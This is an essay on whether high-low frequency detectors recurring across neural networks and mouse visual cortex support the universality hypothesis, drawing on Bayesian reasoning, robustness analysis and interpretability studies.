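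Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that orientation tuning varies within the receptive field of a mouse neuron, and contrast this with the more regular, striped receptive fields of primates. A mouse may therefore make a comparison in V1 that a primate makes in a later area or in a different way. Ding and colleagues call for studies that compare mice with other species, including primates, because primate V1 is organised differently. Researchers who repeat the experiment in monkeys should look beyond V1, especially at V4, where earlier recordings found neurons that prefer blur.

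## Why an unexpected recurring feature may be stronger evidence than an expected one

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis" if artificial networks predicted a feature unknown to biologists, who then found it in a brain. For high-low frequency detectors, the closest anyone has come to this is a partial match in mice. Whether that match counts as extremely strong evidence depends on why surprise should make evidence stronger.

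In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues used their own surprise for a different purpose, to show that researchers can understand unintuitive features as well as obvious ones. When they turned to recurrence, they reasoned in the opposite direction. Having found the detectors in several networks, they wondered whether the feature was so unnatural after all. Neither article contains the general argument that an unexpected feature is better evidence of convergence, which runs as follows:

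1. People who expect a feature know which neurons to examine, and they tend to accept loose matches.
2. They are therefore likely to report the feature in a second network even if nothing pushes different networks towards it.
3. People who do not expect a feature have no description in mind to match, so they are less likely to report its recurrence by mistake.
4. If convergence is real, an expected and an unexpected feature are about equally likely to turn up in the second network.
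5. A report that an unexpected feature recurs therefore favours convergence more strongly than a report about an expected one.

Curve detectors, for example, could lead to a loose match. Olah and colleagues warn that InceptionV1 has many neurons that resemble curve detectors but respond to other shapes, including circles, spirals, S-curves and hourglasses. A researcher who was sure that a second network must have curve detectors could easily mistake neurons like these for them.

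### An example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. Let C be convergence on a certain feature, and let R be a report that the feature recurs. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of C after R = odds of C before R × P(R | C) / P(R | not C)

P(R | C) is the probability of the report if C is true, and P(R | not C) is its probability if C is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

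| | Expected feature | Unexpected feature |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of convergence before the report | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The same as odds | 1 | 0.11 |
| Probability of the report with convergence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the report without convergence | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Odds after the report | 1.9 | 1.06 |
| Probability of convergence after the report | 0.66 | 0.51 |

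People who cannot see why a network would need the unexpected feature have little reason to think that every network will learn it, so its initial probability is lower. The report then multiplies its odds by 9.5, five times the factor for the expected feature. Convergence on the unexpected feature is still less likely than convergence on the expected one, and would be more likely only if its initial probability were above one in six.

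A low initial probability does not strengthen the evidence. If careless matching produced false reports of the unexpected feature half the time, the likelihood ratio would again be 1.9, and the final probability would be only 0.17. The argument therefore depends on the claim that surprised researchers make fewer false reports, and surprise matters only as a sign of an unbiased search. The final probability also depends on the exact rate of false reports, and a rate of 30 per cent would give 0.26.

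Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, similarly distinguishes between raising confidence and reaching high confidence. He considers theorists who derive the same result from several models, each with its own false assumptions. Agreement between the models can raise confidence in the result even if their assumptions are not fully independent, but high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent.

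### Prediction and accommodation

The argument from surprise seems to contradict what many philosophers of science think, which is that data a hypothesis predicts are usually better evidence for it than data it accommodates. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to, and accommodates them if it was designed to fit. Someone who expects curve detectors and then finds them has made a successful prediction, while someone who stumbles on strange neurons and invents a description for them has only accommodated what they saw. On this view, the expected feature should be the better evidence.

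Both arguments can be right, because they concern different errors. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting a hypothesis to accidents of the data. Suppose a researcher describes InceptionV1's neuron 136 as a detector for microphone lattices, hummingbird feathers and so on, adding an entry for each photograph that has excited it. This list fits those photographs but doesn't predict how the neuron will respond to others. The description "fine texture on one side and coarse on the other" fits the same photographs and many new ones.

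Statisticians have formulas for this trade-off. Hitchcock and Sober's argument uses the Akaike Information Criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in a model, L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, and a lower score is better. An extra adjustable quantity improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate by Douglas and Magnus, points out that the formula depends on assumptions that it can't be used to test, and that nothing like it exists for theories and explanations. A description of a neuron in words, for example, has no adjustable quantities to count. The practical protection against overfitting in such cases is a successful prediction.

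Accommodation protects against a different error. Dellsén argues that scientists who already have a hypothesis may have a motive to fabricate data that support it, whereas nobody can tailor data to a hypothesis that does not yet exist. Similar reasoning applies to honest bias, because a researcher who has never thought of high-low frequency detectors cannot be too generous in counting them. The argument from surprise is therefore closer to Dellsén's defence of accommodation than to the case for prediction.

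An unexpected feature can have both advantages if researchers discover it by accident, describe it, and then test the description on new data. Schubert and colleagues did this within InceptionV1 by testing the neurons with synthetic patterns. Their comparison with other networks also tests the description on new data, but it is a weaker test because people matching neurons by eye can disagree about what counts as similar enough.

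The mouse result has the same weakness. Mouse bipartite cells seem to require a fixed pattern on the coarse side, so we would have to loosen the definition of high-low frequency detectors to include them. Such adjustments are sometimes justified. Douglas and Magnus describe how argon did not fit Mendeleev's periodic table until chemists added a column, which soon led to successful predictions of neon and other noble gases. A looser definition of the detectors would gain similar support if it correctly predicted something about mice, for example that the cells' preferred orientations cover the full circle.

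### Surprise depends on the observer

An obvious objection is that surprise depends on what a person already knows. The OpenAI researchers did not expect the detectors, but vision scientists had known most of the ingredients for decades. If surprise made the evidence stronger, researchers would seem to get stronger evidence by knowing less.

The objection confuses two of the numbers in Bayes' rule. The probability of a false report depends on what the searchers had in mind, and the vision scientists' knowledge could not bias a search by people who were not using it. The initial probability of convergence, however, should reflect everything the person weighing the evidence knows. A reader who knows the older research might start at 0.3 instead of 0.1, because that research gives a reason why a visual system would compare textures. With the same likelihood ratio of 9.5, the final probability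 would be 0.80. Convergence is therefore most probable when theory makes a feature plausible and the people who find it were not thinking of the theory.

Philosophers use a similar idea to decide what counts as a prediction. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Many philosophers still count the oddity as a prediction of the theory because Einstein seemingly did not use it to construct the theory. Douglas and Magnus call this use-novelty. In that sense, the detectors in InceptionV1 partly confirm a prediction of the filter–rectify–filter model, because vision scientists did not base the model on InceptionV1. The confirmation is partial because the standard model has no opposed pair of fine and coarse channels.

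The OpenAI researchers also had expectations. They expected most neurons to have a simple explanation, and people who believe that may settle for a neat description too soon. Because the researchers did not expect high-low frequency detectors, they were less likely to see them everywhere, but they could still have seen some tidy feature everywhere. The experiments with synthetic patterns are better protection against that mistake.

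### What happens after the first discovery

A more serious difficulty is that only the first discovery of a recurring feature has to be a surprise. Once the OpenAI researchers had described the detectors in InceptionV1, they knew what to look for in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, so the detectors were now an expected feature. In the invented example, each of these later matches should therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

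The argument from surprise therefore applies fully only if separate groups find the same feature without guiding each other. For high-low frequency detectors, this may have happened twice. Entezari and Bair found similar neurons in AlexNet while studying preferences for blur, and published their results before *Zoom In* appeared. Ding and colleagues apparently discovered the two-part structure in mouse neurons before they compared it with the network feature. If an unguided match has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, a guided match has a ratio of 1.9, and the errors in the two matches are independent, the odds rise from 0.11 to about 2, which is a probability of 0.67.

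Neither match was completely unguided. Entezari and Bair were already looking for neurons sensitive to blur, so a neuron that responds to the edge of a blurred region was close to what they had in mind. Ding and colleagues may have discovered their cells without guidance, but they knew the description of the detectors when they judged that the cells resembled them. The experiments on live mice limit how much bias could have affected the description of the cells, but not how generously someone compares the cells with the detectors.

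Researchers can restore some of the protection by having a program do the matching with a fixed definition. If they match by eye, they can at least do it without knowing which images come from a trained network and which from an untrained one.

### Unpublished failures

Researchers may also publish their successes and forget the rest. Douglas and Magnus recount a thought experiment by the philosopher Eric Barnes about someone who correctly predicts a series of coin tosses. The feat stops being impressive once we learn that the predictor is one of a huge number of people making such predictions, because somebody was bound to succeed.

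How much unpublished failures matter depends on what failed. Suppose researchers notice 100 surprising features, and networks actually converge on ten of them. With the probabilities from the example, the researchers will report about 9.5 of those ten as recurring, and will mistakenly report nine of the other 90. About half of the reports are correct, which is the 0.51 in the table. That share stays the same whether or not the researchers mention the features that did not recur, so leaving them out does not weaken the case for high-low frequency detectors.

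A reader who sees only the recurring features cannot tell whether they are typical, which weakens the case for universality in general. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that further work would have to show whether the recurrence of some low-level features was "the exception or the rule".

Failed searches for the same feature in other networks are more damaging. Suppose a guided search produces a false match half the time. If researchers examine three networks and find the detectors in all three, false matches alone would produce that result only one time in eight. But if they examine ten networks and publish three matches, false matches alone would produce at least three about 95 per cent of the time. The published pictures would look the same in both cases. The OpenAI researchers did not say how many networks they had examined, so nobody can calculate how strong their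 evidence is from the matches they showed.

### Networks as dependent witnesses

Several witnesses are more convincing than one only if they have not all made the same mistake. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, examined this principle for science as a whole. Wimsatt calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. If each of m methods has probability p of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is

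pᵐ

With five methods that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, this is one in 100,000. The formula fails if the methods have a common weakness. Let s be the probability that a shared cause misleads all of them at once. The probability that all are wrong is then

s + (1 − s) pᵐ

If s is 0.05, the result is slightly above 0.05, and a sixth or a hundredth method with the same weakness hardly changes it.

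Wimsatt's main example of false robustness comes from biology. Many theorists had concluded from mathematical models that group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals, could rarely be important. Michael Wade then found strong group selection in experiments with flour beetles. He examined twelve of the models and found that they drew on the same five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of the five, and five models contained them all. The models had seemed to support one another because they differed in many other ways.

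Most published examples of high-low frequency detectors come from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. If something about ImageNet or convolution produces the detectors, they will appear in all these networks, and researchers will be right that the feature recurs but may be wrong about why.

Surprise does not reduce this risk, because a shared cause puts the feature into every network regardless of who looks for it. It reduces only the risk of mistaken matches, which matter less as the number of networks grows. Suppose that guided searches have a false match rate of 0.5, unguided ones a rate of 0.1, and that s is 0.05. For five networks, the formula gives 0.08 for guided searches and 0.05 for unguided ones. Guided searches are therefore only 1.6 times as likely to mislead, compared with five times for a single network without a shared cause. Surprise is most valuable when there are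 few matches, and once many similar networks have been examined, it is more useful to add different kinds of networks.

The mouse is physically very different from InceptionV1, but that difference alone is not enough to justify an argument from robustness. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Menon distinguishes evidence that depends on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent. This caution applies most to the parts of the mouse study that Ding and colleagues tested only in their convolutional model.

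### Which rivals each discovery rules out

Complete independence may be too much to ask. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that even famous examples of robust results do not meet that standard. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected a peculiarity of that plant's pollen, but other pollen moved too. Powdered minerals also moved in the same way, which ruled out living matter as the cause. These experiments shared most of their equipment and many possible sources of error, but they were still convincing because each ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had left open. The remaining explanation was that invisible movements within the liquid push the particles around.

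On this account, the number of networks with high-low frequency detectors matters less than which explanations each one rules out. A second network is a useful test if we would expect it to have the detectors if convergence is real, but not if a particular rival explanation is true. Suppose a network has a 90 per cent chance of developing the detectors if convergence is real. If the rival explanation is that they result from a peculiarity of ImageNet, another network trained on ImageNet is also about 90 per cent likely to have them under that rival, so finding them there has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither explanation. A network trained on different images might have only a 20 per cent chance under the rival, so finding them there has a ratio of 4.5 in favour of convergence.

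| Rival explanation | Test that could rule it out | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky starting weights | Retrain from new random weights | The detectors formed repeatedly |
| A quirk of one architecture | Search other convolutional designs | Found in several |
| The photographs in ImageNet | Train on other photographs | A few candidates |
| Convolution | Search vision transformers | A loose match in DINOv2 |
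| Blur from camera lenses | Train on images without blur | No published test |

*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account for results that scientists derive from models, where changing one unrealistic assumption leaves many others in place. Trained networks have an advantage over such models because researchers can change the data or the architecture, train again and see what happens. But researchers still change only a few things at a time, and their results don't rule out rival explanations that nobody has thought of.

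### The comparison with convergent evolution

Biologists face much the same question when unrelated animals evolve similar bodies. In *Wonderful Life*, Stephen Jay Gould argued that rerunning the history of life would produce a radically different outcome. Critics replied with long lists of examples of convergent evolution, in which similar forms arose more than once. For example, ichthyosaurs (marine reptiles) and dolphins (mammals) both evolved flippers.

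Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, agree that such cases can act as natural experiments, but object to treating them all as equally important. An outcome is robust only relative to some starting point. Ichthyosaurs and dolphins both descended from animals with four limbs and inherited much of the same developmental machinery. Their flippers are good evidence that life in water favours flippers in animals that already have limbs, but poor evidence that such limbs would evolve again if history restarted before the first vertebrates. On Gould's view, we should even expect many repetitions among related animals, because they share inherited constraints that keep limiting what can evolve.

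In artificial networks, the counterpart of inherited development is whatever engineers carry over from one design to the next. InceptionV1 and InceptionV4 come from the same design tradition, use convolution, and were trained by the same method on the same collection of photographs. Finding high-low frequency detectors in both supports the claim that a convolutional network that learns to classify photographs will probably develop them. The broader claim that any good visual system will develop them needs evidence from systems with little in common.

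Finding the feature in a mouse is stronger evidence than finding it in another ImageNet classifier, because a mouse brain has no weights that engineers copied from elsewhere. The two systems are not fully independent, since engineers have long borrowed ideas from research on the visual cortex, including the local receptive fields of convolutional networks. That borrowing could help explain why both have neurons that respond to small regions, but it does not by itself explain why such a neuron should prefer fine texture on one side and something coarser on the other.

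### A recurring feature can have several explanations

The recurrence of high-low frequency detectors can show that training tends to produce them, but not what they are for or how the rest of the network uses them. A particular explanation of the feature could still be wrong even if the feature recurs.

The toy networks of Méloux and colleagues illustrate the difference. A network could compute the XOR of two inputs as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two such algorithms on one small network, and both matched its internal states perfectly. They then trained more networks with different starting weights and sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training new networks did not remove the ambiguity.

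If two explanations predict equally strongly that a second network will fit them, finding that it does gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't favor either one. The same is true of a thousandth network. Recurrence can rule out an explanation that relies on an accident in one network, but it can't help us choose between explanations that apply equally well to all of them.

High-low frequency detectors might form because blurred backgrounds reveal the outlines of objects, because different surfaces have different textures, or because changes in detail help a network estimate distance. Ordinary photographs contain all three cues, so finding the detectors in networks trained on them is compatible with all three explanations. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training networks on images that lack one of the cues.

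Methods of analysis can recur as well. Schubert and colleagues, for example, chose to extract two factors from every network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the explanations changed. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, in contrast to the more reassuring result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

A method can also give consistent results on one network without showing what other networks contain. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps only the parts of a circuit that survive small changes to the data. The researchers ran it 40 times on each of 100 ImageNet categories. On average, two circuits for the same category shared 97 per cent of the parts that appeared in either. This is good evidence that the procedure is stable, but every run used the same model, so the result cannot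 show whether a newly trained model would have the same circuit.

### When recurrence is informative

We can learn much from a feature's recurrence only if accurate networks can work in different ways. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that they can. The researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

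To find the neurons that carried the answer, He and colleagues replaced the activations of a group of neurons with those from a different input, and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest group that achieved this more than 90 per cent of the time had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. With a stricter threshold of 95 per cent, some language models needed two attention heads, the units that move information between words, and others needed three, although the models differed only in their random starting point.

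Networks that behave alike therefore need not have the same parts. When several networks do develop the same feature, as with high-low frequency detectors, the fact that they all classify photographs well is not enough to explain the similarity. But a difference in the number of neurons would not by itself rule out a shared feature.

He and colleagues also calculated how much evidence a claim about a mechanism requires. Let D* be the average information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim would be false, using the best available mix of experiments. If α is the accepted risk of a false claim, any method that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

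ln(1/α) / D*

trials. For a 5 per cent risk and a D* of 0.1, that is about 30 trials. If D* is zero, because the available experiments give the same results either way, no number of trials will ever be enough.

One of their examples involves two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give identical outputs for every input at a certain delay, so observing those outputs can't distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Similarly, observing the same feature in more networks may not distinguish between explanations, while an intervention inside one network can settle the question quickly. He and colleagues also used interventions to confirm 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Researchers can therefore still pursue explanations despite non-identifiability,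 provided they make specific claims and choose experiments that could prove them wrong.

One such intervention would be to switch off the high-low frequency detectors in several networks. This would test whether boundary detectors depend on them in each network, which recurrence alone cannot show.

The number of rival explanations may also depend on the task. Yavuz found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. If image classifiers are similar, there might be fewer rival explanations of the detectors for photographs that the network classifies with high confidence, though nobody seems to have tested this.

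The detectors are unusually well studied across networks for this field. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, argues that when researchers identify a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether it exists in a larger version, in a copy trained with a different random seed, or earlier in training. For high-low frequency detectors, there is at least some evidence about other architectures and random seeds.

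The order in which features form during training could provide further evidence. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that two circuits must perform the same function to count as the same, but that other similarities, such as forming in the same way during training, can increase confidence in the match. Researchers could save copies of several networks as they learn and check whether neurons for fine and coarse texture always appear before the detectors that compare them. If the order differed between networks, the detectors might still respond to the same images, but it would be harder to argue that all the networks develop them in the same way.
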